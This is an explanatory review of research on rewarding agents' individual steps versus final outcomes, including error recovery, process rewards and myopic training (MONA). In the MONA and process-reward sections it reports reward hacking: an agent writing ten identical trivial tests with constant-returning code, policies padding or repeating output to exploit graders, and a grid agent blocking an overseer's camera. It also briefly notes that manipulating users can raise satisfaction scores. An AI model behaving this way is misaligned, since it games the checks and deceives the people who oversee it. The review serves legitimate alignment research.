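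METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't settle how much outcome rewards added either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers eleven weeks of work with access to the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. METR also thinks that most of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with research, which is separate from the benefit of any particular kind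 of reward.

To compare the gains properly, researchers would need to test the same model before and after outcome training on both kinds of work. The Olmo results come closest, showing a clear gain in judging methods and almost none in spotting invented statistics. In an early comparison reported in *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, people preferred the answers of o1-preview, the first public version of o1, to GPT-4o's for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but they preferred GPT-4o's for personal writing.

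## What does training on whole tasks change in an agent's behaviour?

Training on whole tasks seems to make small agents better at recovering from mistakes, but not at taking ordinary steps. In experiments published in November 2026, a model trained on outcomes chose the better next step in fewer than half of ordinary situations, but in about two-thirds of situations that followed an error.

An agent can get through a long task by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. In myopic training, immediate ratings can clearly help an agent make fewer mistakes, but whether they can also teach it to repair them depends on which situations the raters see.

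### Two ways to finish a long task

Suppose that every step goes right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through $t$ steps is $p^t$, so an agent has probability $s$ of finishing a task of length

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. Getting better at single steps could therefore make an agent competent at long tasks, even if training never rewarded those steps based on how the whole task turned out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

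Repairing mistakes can have the same effect. If an agent still gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps are fatal, so it again has even odds of finishing about 693 steps, not counting the extra ones it spends on repairs. Even if its error rate rose to 1.2%, the same repair rate would give it even odds of finishing about 577 steps, more than eight times the original 69.

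Real agents don't fit the simple formula very well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applies it to METR's data on task length, treating the risk of failure as constant for each minute the task would take a human. On that assumption, the tasks an agent finishes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

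Zhao argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk of failure changes within a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the average risk can appear to fall with length even when it stays constant within every task. Zhao therefore had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through chains of 24 simple calculations and chains of 48 that began with the same 24. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An agent's reliability on short tasks may therefore overstate its reliability on the same steps within a longer task.

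### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors also aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

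The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an old error didn't count twice. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

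The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success at the task rather than continue the pattern in the conversation. But the experiment also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason for the stable accuracy.

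Failed actions also do some harm in more realistic tasks. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to do things like pick up an egg. They paused attempts partway through and inserted one to three failed commands with their error messages, without changing the household or the number of remaining actions. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting harmless text of the same length.

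That effect is much smaller than a simple comparison of attempts would suggest. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with no failed commands, and in 6.7% of attempts where failed commands filled at least 40% of the history. Much of that gap probably exists because harder tasks cause more errors and are also less likely to be completed.

### Worse steps but more finished tasks

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the same models before and after outcome training. They mainly used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them with GRPO.

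The researchers chose two tasks in which software could score each step. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The rules are simple enough for software to calculate each move's exact action value, assuming perfect play for the remaining turns. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails, and tries again. Each submission's score is the share of tests it passes.

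Zhu and colleagues collected equal numbers of situations from each version's attempts, using the 4-billion-parameter model. In each situation, they sampled 16 next actions from each version and compared the average scores. They then repeated the comparison after introducing an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the situation if the move left the agent farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program, and they kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests.

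| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained version chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an error where it chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success rate from those error situations, trained version | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Success rate from those error situations, original version | 38.6% | 22.9% |

Submitting a rough program to find out which tests fail may be a sensible way to work, but it would get a low programming score. The FrozenLake score doesn't have this problem because it counts everything that can follow from a move. The trained version did no better on that score in ordinary situations.

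Zhu and colleagues describe the artificial errors in this experiment as proxies, but they found a similar advantage with real mistakes. They took 191 unfinished attempts containing a faulty call to a software tool, about half from each version of the model. The trained version corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

The agent's individual steps got worse during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole attempt rose by 0.331, while the average score for single steps, measured on a fixed set of situations, fell by 0.097. This can happen because the reward is the same whether the agent's first program works or its fifth one does. With ten turns available, a careless first draft lowers the expected reward very little, so training does little to improve it.

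The trained version therefore needs enough turns to show its advantage. This table gives the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Task | Full turn limit | Original, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Original, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
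| BFCL (tool use) | 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Some FrozenLake maps are impossible to cross in a quarter of the turns. But a DeepCoder-MT program can be right on the first turn, so the turn limit can't explain why the trained version did worse there.

An agent that does better on the first turn can do worse over the whole task. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent gets 50% of its programs right on the first turn and fixes 20% of the remaining failures on each later turn. Another gets only 40% right on the first turn but fixes 40% of the remaining failures on each later turn. The second agent is ahead after two turns, with 64% of its programs right compared with 60% for the first. After ten turns, it has over 99% right, compared with about 93%.

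### What a rater of single steps would miss

Raters who scored only the ordinary situations in Zhu's experiment, even with perfect accuracy, would have had no reason to prefer the trained version. They might also have seen little unusual about its actions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original version assigned similar probabilities to the trained version's individual actions and to its own. But the trained version's complete successful attempts were much more likely under the trained version than under the original. Small changes in the probability of each action can add up over a long attempt.

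But the ability to recover does show up in single steps. After an error, the trained version usually chose a step with a higher score, so a good rater who saw the agent in that situation could reward the step immediately. Preference training on conversations that an older model began may rarely include such situations. A myopically trained agent that works through whole tasks, with a rating at every step, would also get ratings for its repairs.

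The experiments don't measure how much capability an agent would lose if it were trained only on immediate human feedback. No human rated any steps, and Zhu and colleagues didn't train a myopic agent for comparison. The original models weren't trained purely on preferences either, since Qwen3 had already been through reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence on turns in two 8-billion-parameter models from other families, but much larger models might already recover well without training on whole tasks.

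Recovery is also less useful when mistakes can't be undone. An agent can rewrite a program that fails its tests, but it may not be able to reverse a payment or restore a deleted database. Zhu and colleagues warn about using outcome-trained agents for work with irreversible mistakes. A careful agent trained on immediate ratings might do better at such work than one that learned to rely on retrying.

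### Do other studies find better recovery?

An agent that recovers from a mistake can succeed almost as often as one that avoids it. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts at ALFWorld tasks by three Qwen3 models. In 59% of them, the agent took at least one action that moved it farther from finishing the task, and the first such action typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30. The researchers replayed Qwen3-8B's attempts from that first mistake. Correcting it raised the success rate from 8% to 59%. Leaving it in place but choosing the best action on each of the next two turns raised the rate to 58%.

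However, He and colleagues note that outcome training can reward a recovery only if an attempt happens to contain one. They add guidance from a larger model, which reads each attempt, picks out likely mistakes, and gives a better action for that turn and for the next few. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with both this guidance and outcome rewards succeeded at 93.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 35.3% for outcome rewards alone. It recovered from serious mistakes about nine times as often as the original model. So feedback on well-chosen single steps can teach recovery much better than outcomes do, although the larger model had access to each attempt's outcome when it looked for mistakes.

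Wang's results on recovery are mixed. In ALFWorld, outcome training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in attempts containing an error from 8.2% to 21.0%. On mathematics problems where the model could run code, the rate fell from 49.3% to 26.2%. These changes may arise partly because training also affects which attempts contain errors. If a trained model makes errors only on the hardest problems, its success rate after errors can fall even if it has become better at recovering.

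Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, explain the benefit of outcome training differently. They found that it mainly made their agent better at using what it retrieved, and didn't teach it to make longer chains of searches. The agent answered questions that required two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. With 64 attempts per question, outcome training raised the number it could solve from 77 to 81 out of 100, while imitating expert searches on the same training problems lowered it to 73. On a single attempt, the outcome-trained agent succeeded 33.5% of the time, against 36.3% for the original. The four-question gain could easily be chance, but the lower single-attempt score fits Zhu's finding that outcome training doesn't improve everything at once.

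Agents based on larger models often recover from errors without help, but not reliably. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents resolved 725 of them, and the share ranged from 33% to 66% depending on the model and the type of task.

*SecondChance* (2026) uses a stricter test that counts only complete recoveries. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely 16% of the time without help and 27% when given a repair plan, though some of the errors were impossible to fix. In one test environment, 40 of the 84 attempts that passed the task's final check had left the original error in place. An outcome reward based on that check would have reinforced all 40, whereas a person watching each step might have noticed the error.

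### Exact scores for every step

Accurate feedback on each step can remove much of the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found. When they trained an agent in FrozenLake with the exact action values as rewards, it performed well with both few and many turns. The earlier result about perfect foresight would suggest this, though Zhu and colleagues were trying to improve ordinary reinforcement learning, not to make it myopic.

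GiGPO, a method that compares the later results of different actions taken from the same situation, also helped in FrozenLake without needing exact values. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 38.4% of tasks with a quarter of the turns, compared with 28.7% after GRPO. It also chose better steps than the original model, both in ordinary situations and after errors. But GiGPO needs several attempts to pass through the same situation, which happens often in a small grid but rarely in programming, where two attempts seldom produce identical code. On DeepCoder-MT, the trained model's steps were again no better than the original's.

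Exact values weren't available for tool use. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, score each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out. They gave the judge the task, the history and the number of turns left, and instructed it to give full credit to necessary intermediate steps. This is close to immediate feedback with foresight, except that a model gives it. But the judge couldn't consistently provide good enough scores, particularly on the tool-use tasks.

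Outcome rewards can also produce better steps if the agent may not have time to fix its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues randomly varied the turn limit during training, told the agent how many turns it had left, and gave no reward for unfinished tasks. When given a quarter of the turns, agents trained this way solved 7.5 percentage points more tasks on average than agents always trained with the full limit, and they performed about as well as those agents when given all the turns. Their step quality also stayed stable or improved slightly during training. Careless early steps therefore result partly from generous turn limits, and comparing a myopically trained agent only with one trained under such limits could understate how much capability myopic training loses.

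## Is rewarding each step as good as rewarding the result?

Rewarding each step can work better than rewarding only the result, depending on where the step rewards come from. The most successful methods for long tasks compute them from final results or from a known right answer. Their results show that agents learn better when credit goes to the right steps, but not whether a person's judgement of each step would be enough. Only one of the experiments below comes close to testing that.

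### One solution scored three ways

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.) illustrates step labels with a school algebra problem in which a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The correct numerator is 14. Suppose a model gets every line right until the last, where it writes 7. The table shows three ways to score this attempt, using invented probabilities of success. The model starts with a 50% chance of success, so the average outcome reward is 0.5.

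| Line | Outcome reward minus average | Correct so far? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | −0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| The denominator is 3x − 7 | −0.5 | 1 | 60% | +0.10 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | −0.5 | 1 | 80% | +0.20 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | −0.5 | 1 | 85% | +0.05 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | −0.5 | 1 | 90% | +0.05 |
| x = 7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0% | −0.90 |

The outcome reward is reliable, since software can compare 7 with 14, but it discourages all six lines even though five are right. As in the bug example, this unfair blame averages out over many attempts, but that takes much longer when one score covers a long attempt. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for an AIME problem, and that agents' attempts routinely exceed 100,000.

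Outcome rewards can also reinforce nonsensical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was asked how many face masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer.

Correctness labels identify the bad line exactly, but someone has to supply them, and they give a pointless correct line as much credit as a useful one. Rewarding progress, the change in the chance of success at each line, avoids giving credit to pointless lines. The progress values add up to −0.5, the same as the outcome reward minus the average, so they divide the penalty for the failure among the lines. Restarts like those in *VinePPO* can estimate progress, but they take a lot of compute and need an answer key.

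### Two early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato's team at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. One of their methods is very close to myopic training, because it gave a line no credit for anything that came after it. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next line, a reward model trained on people's labels of individual steps picked the best, and the model continued from there. It then learned to imitate the solutions built this way.

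In the main alternative, a reward model trained on final answers picked the best of 96 complete solutions. A third version simply kept solutions with the right answer. All three started from a model that had imitated human solutions. The table gives the share of wrong answers on 1,319 test problems:

| Further training | One answer | Majority vote of 96 | Chosen from 96 with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
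| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Keep solutions with the right answer | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| Reward model trained on step labels, line by line | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

When the model gave a single answer, line-by-line training improved results about two-thirds as much as the best method did. With 96 attempts to choose from, the two methods were practically equal. In all three columns, line-by-line training also did slightly better than keeping solutions with the right answer.

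This is encouraging for myopic training, but information about results reached the step scores in two ways. First, Uesato and colleagues showed labellers a reference solution and the model's complete attempt, then asked them to find the first major mistake. A line counted as a mistake if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Second, with only 1,560 labelled solutions, the researchers started the step-label reward model from a copy of the one trained on final answers.

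The reward model trained on final answers had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant that manipulates its users, by contrast, may get higher satisfaction scores for doing so.

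Lightman's team at OpenAI used harder problems and far more step labels. They had one fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. A reward model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

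The reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each line was right. If it gave the first five lines of the algebra solution 0.98 each and the last line 0.05, the solution's score would be about 0.05. A correct solution with 0.98 for all six lines would score about 0.89.

The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both methods, with labels from the large step-label model instead of humans. Training on step labels again worked better than training on result labels, at every amount of data tested.

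But this experiment compares ways of choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote those solutions. Their result shows that step labels produce a better judge, but not whether a policy trained on that judge's scores would solve more problems. Training is a harder test for a judge because the policy shifts towards solutions that the judge overrates.

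### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. Using a model to grade steps also invites reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and developers have to keep retraining the grader.

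Only the first two reasons are specific to rewarding steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models on reasoning tasks, including those that judge final results, because of reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. It checked answers with fixed rules instead. For general requests, which fixed rules couldn't judge, DeepSeek used reward models based on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

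*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of such hacking. The researchers trained a model to judge answers and write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human critiques. When they rewarded the share of human points the model covered, it learned to write far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalised superfluous points. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

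One model trained on summed step scores learned to pad its attempts by continuing to "think". Myopic training would remove a reason to add extra steps, but it wouldn't stop a model from repeating itself within a single response if the grader overrates such responses.

### Does learning from results need much more data?

Outcome rewards look much less informative than step rewards, but under some conditions a learner can recover the missing details. In the same way, someone who sees only the totals of many restaurant bills can work out what each dish costs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a proof. Their method takes stored attempts with only a total reward $R$ each and finds the step rewards that best explain the totals:

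$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2$$

It then fills in the estimated step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

leaving out a factor for the number of reward functions considered. $C$ measures coverage. If the policy takes some step in some situation ten times as often as the policy that produced the data, $C$ is at least 10. The proof makes three main assumptions:

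- The outcome is the sum of true step rewards, each of which depends only on the current situation and action.
- The stored attempts cover the situations and actions that a better policy would choose.
- The true reward function is among those that the method considers.

Under these assumptions, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, except for factors that grow as a power of the task's length. By this bound, a task ten times as long could need up to a thousand times as many attempts, though the actual increase may be smaller.

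Coverage is a bigger problem for language models. If a new policy is twice as likely as the policy that generated the data to choose each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole attempt. When many routes lead to the same situation, the data only has to cover individual steps, so $C$ can stay small. But when the situation is all the text so far, each situation has only one history, so covering the last step means covering the whole attempt, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Worst-case guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coverage, so the theory gives step rewards no advantage here either, but it becomes a poor guide to how much data a language model needs.

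The answer can also change when an agent collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two kinds of reward are again nearly equivalent under a coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step tasks with many unknown quantities. If the agent sees step rewards, the number of attempts it needs grows with the square of the number of unknowns. If it sees only outcomes, the number grows exponentially.

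Neither paper deals with myopic training on human judgement. In both, the step rewards are true by assumption and the algorithm maximises their sum.

### Rewarding progress

Jia and colleagues also show which outcome-based scores make safe step rewards. Let $A^\mu$ be the advantage of each step if some other policy $\mu$ were to finish the task. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

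Maximising the summed advantages gives the same best policy as maximising the outcome, because $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. This holds even if $\mu$ is bad at the task. Using the chance of success itself as the step reward can give a different best policy. In the algebra example, rewriting 5x = 6x − 14 in another form leaves the chance at 90%, so each pointless rewrite would add another 0.9 to the total reward, whereas a reward for progress would add zero.

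Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) saw this failure in practice in *Rewarding Progress*. When they rewarded each step by a strong solver's chance of succeeding from there, the trained models only rephrased the question. The solver could still find the answer after a useless rephrasing, so the rephrasing scored well.

They had more success rewarding progress, which they measured by having a "prover" model finish partial solutions and checking its answers. They trained a network to predict the prover's progress and added its predictions to the outcome reward. Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary outcome training already estimates the policy's progress. A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from almost any partial solution.

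Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%. For a prover that gets four tries and needs only one to succeed, the same step raises the chance from 34% to 59%, so the step looks more important. For a prover with 32 tries, the chance rises from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the step seems to make almost no difference. In Setlur's search experiments, four tries generally worked best.

Earlier automated step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. With progress rewards, models of 2 and 9 billion parameters ended up more than 7 percentage points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models, so a rater may be able to teach a system more capable than itself. However, this prover had an answer key showing which of its attempts worked.

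### Step credit for long tasks in 2026

Methods for agents now try to get step credit without paying for so many restarts. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions by searching through documents, with up to 60 uses of a tool per attempt. After each use, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how probable the known right answer is, given everything the agent has found. The remaining gap $d$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A turn earns

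$$\log\frac{d_{\text{before}}}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of about 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so a redundant search adds nothing. A search often finds just a link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens it. TRACE therefore also gives each turn some of the credit from the next two turns, and adds these credits to the usual outcome reward.

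*PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no answer key for individual steps. It compares two attempts that share a history, one of which ends better than the other, and finds the first choice where they differ. It records these choices over recent training and increases the penalty for any kind of choice that keeps appearing in the worse attempts but not in the better ones.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, compare the rewards that followed a step with those that followed steps in similarly worded situations. Unlike GiGPO, their method, ProxMO, doesn't need the situations to be identical. The table compares all three methods with GRPO, which used only outcomes:

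| Method and test | Model size | Success with GRPO | Success with step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, searching a fixed set of documents | 4 billion | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| TRACE, same test | 30 billion | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| PEARL, coding tasks across simulated apps | 4 billion | 38.4% | 43.6% |
| PEARL, same test | 8 billion | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| PEARL, household tasks in ALFWorld | 4 billion | 94.6% | 97.9% |
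| ProxMO, household tasks in ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| ProxMO, same test | 7 billion | 79.8% | 94.5% |

These gains aren't all due to better step credit. PEARL builds on ARPO, a method that already branches attempts at promising points, and on the app tasks ARPO accounts for more than half of the improvement over GRPO. ProxMO also weights whole attempts according to task difficulty, although removing its step credit hurt performance more than removing that weighting. ProxMO's large gains in ALFWorld are also partly due to a weak starting point. Yang's team, using different models and settings, reached about 95% in ALFWorld with GRPO alone.

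Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters which steps are penalized by applying PEARL's extra penalties to randomly chosen parts of the same failed attempts. Success on the easier app tasks fell from 57.7% to 49.2%, below the 53.4% average for ARPO, which adds no extra penalties. Each version of this test was a single training run, but the result suggests that feedback on the wrong steps can be worse than no step feedback. A human rater who regularly blamed the wrong step might do similar harm.

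### How much of this is evidence for human step ratings?

Very little of it is, because almost all of these step rewards contain information about results:

| Method | Source of the step score | How far back the score counts | Final result also rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato's line-by-line training | People with a reference solution | That line | No |
| Setlur's progress reward | Restarts checked against the answer | That line | Yes |
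| TRACE | Probability of the known answer | That turn and the two before it | Yes |
| PEARL | Branches with different results | A penalty at one choice, on top of credit for the whole attempt | Yes |
| ProxMO | Rewards that came later | All earlier steps, with a discount | Yes |

Setlur's progress reward shows why the horizon alone can be misleading. Each bonus counts only for its own line, as in myopic training, but it comes from a prover whose finished solutions someone has checked. Every line also receives the outcome reward.

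This reliance on outcomes comes partly from how researchers define the subject. Zhang's survey labels a method "core" only if it changes how a signal derived from outcomes is divided among actions, and 56 of its 69 papers qualify. The survey also treats scores from AI judges and process reward models as proxies until someone has checked them against what happens when the task continues.

TRACE comes closest to showing how an immediate rater might help on a long task. Its frozen model scores a turn without needing the agent's final answer, and a person who knew the correct answer could probably also see when a document brought the agent closer to it. But Tao and colleagues never trained an agent on turn credit alone. When they gave turn credit too much weight relative to the outcome, success fell from 35.6% to 31.1%, barely above the 30.0% from outcomes alone. They also expect the method to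 be harder to apply to tasks with long or open-ended results, such as a change to many files of code, which have no short correct answer for the rater to know.

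## What happened when short-sighted training was tried with far-sighted ratings?

In the main experiments on MONA, which combines myopic training with far-sighted ratings, the myopic agents earned less reward than ordinary ones but did the intended task better. They wrote better programs in a simple coding task, and in a small grid world they did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for ordinary agents. But Farquhar and colleagues built every task so that the outcome reward was wrong, so the results can't show how much capability is lost through myopic training when the outcome reward is right.

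### Tests that were too easy

The coding task is the one described earlier, in which an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on simple Python problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. Each attempt had two steps with separate rewards:

1. The model wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model rated each one, giving 1 point if the test used a valid input and expected the right output, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The average was the main part of the reward. The instructions for rating said nothing about whether the tests covered the whole problem.
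2. The model wrote the program. The reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

Both kinds of training used these rewards, with the first step's reward weighted at a tenth of the second's. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the program's score to the step that wrote the tests.

Suppose a thorough set of tests gets a rating of 0.95 and the program then passes 70% of them, while an easy set gets 0.85 and the program passes them all. These figures are invented and leave out the length penalty. With the ratings multiplied by 0.1, ordinary training compares 0.095 + 0.7 = 0.795 for the thorough tests with 0.085 + 1 = 1.085 for the easy ones, so it favours easy tests. Myopic training compares only 0.095 with 0.085 at the first step, so it favours thorough tests.

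After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The myopic agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing programs that returned a constant. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the ordinary agents earned more reward but wrote worse programs.

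The ratings used to train the myopic agent contained very little foresight. A rater can check at once whether a test is correct, and a rating for correctness alone gives an agent no reason to prefer a thorough set to ten copies of an easy test. Lindner told Filan that the rating model probably also gave somewhat higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But the team never tried a rating based purely on correctness, and the good result depended partly on this unstated preference and partly on the agent not being inclined to write trivial tests in the first place.

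The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. Gemini was already so good at these problems that training could hardly have improved it, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Some of the gain probably came from recovering skills that this instruction had suppressed, which is easier than learning new ones.

In a second task, an agent had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. Myopic training reached roughly the best score possible without that information, and ordinary training scored higher.

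### A camera and two boxes

The third task was a grid world small enough for the researchers to vary the training horizon and the quality of the forecasts separately. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole undetected.

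The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. In an example with invented step counts, the intended behaviour of pushing in one box takes 8 steps and scores 0.92, while the exploit of blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 25 steps and scores 1.75. The researchers' own measure of success subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, which gives the exploit a score of −0.25.

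Farquhar and colleagues simulated a rater by calculating the best policy under this corrected measure and using that policy's values as the approval. This rater doesn't need to recognise the exploit. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the policy that those values are based on would never take advantage of a blocked camera.

They then added random noise to the approval and trained agents with horizons from 1 step, which is MONA, to 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Three kinds of behaviour appeared:

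| Training horizon | With exact approval | With noisy approval |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Intended behaviour | Often fails to get any box into the hole |
| Intermediate | Intended behaviour, until the exploit comes within reach | Intended behaviour, once the horizon is long enough |
| Up to the full 50 steps | Exploitation | Exploitation |

Lindner recalled that with noisy approval, a horizon of about 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour. More noise raised the minimum horizon the agent needed but barely changed the horizon at which exploitation began, so the safe range narrowed. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without exploiting the camera.

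A one-step agent is so sensitive to noise because a single useful step gains so little. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so being one step closer to the goal is worth only 0.01 more. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is ten times that difference and will often make a wasted step look better than a useful one. An agent that counts the next ten steps includes the full point for a box eight steps from the hole, and noise of that size can't easily outweigh it. The exploit takes more steps, so it becomes attractive only at longer horizons.

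Farquhar and colleagues also removed the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it exploited the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a box. Very poor ratings can therefore lead to more exploitation than no ratings.

On larger grids, both the intended behaviour and the exploit needed longer horizons. When the agent had to use two or three boxes to block the camera, it could train with a longer horizon before it began to use the exploit. In real tasks, trainers won't know how many steps the easiest exploit takes, so they would have to guess a horizon and err on the short side.

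Lindner said that noise did much less damage than he had expected. But he and Filan both recognised that random noise is an optimistic model of human error, because raters can also share a bias. A longer horizon might still correct a shared bias, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Counting real rewards for a few steps

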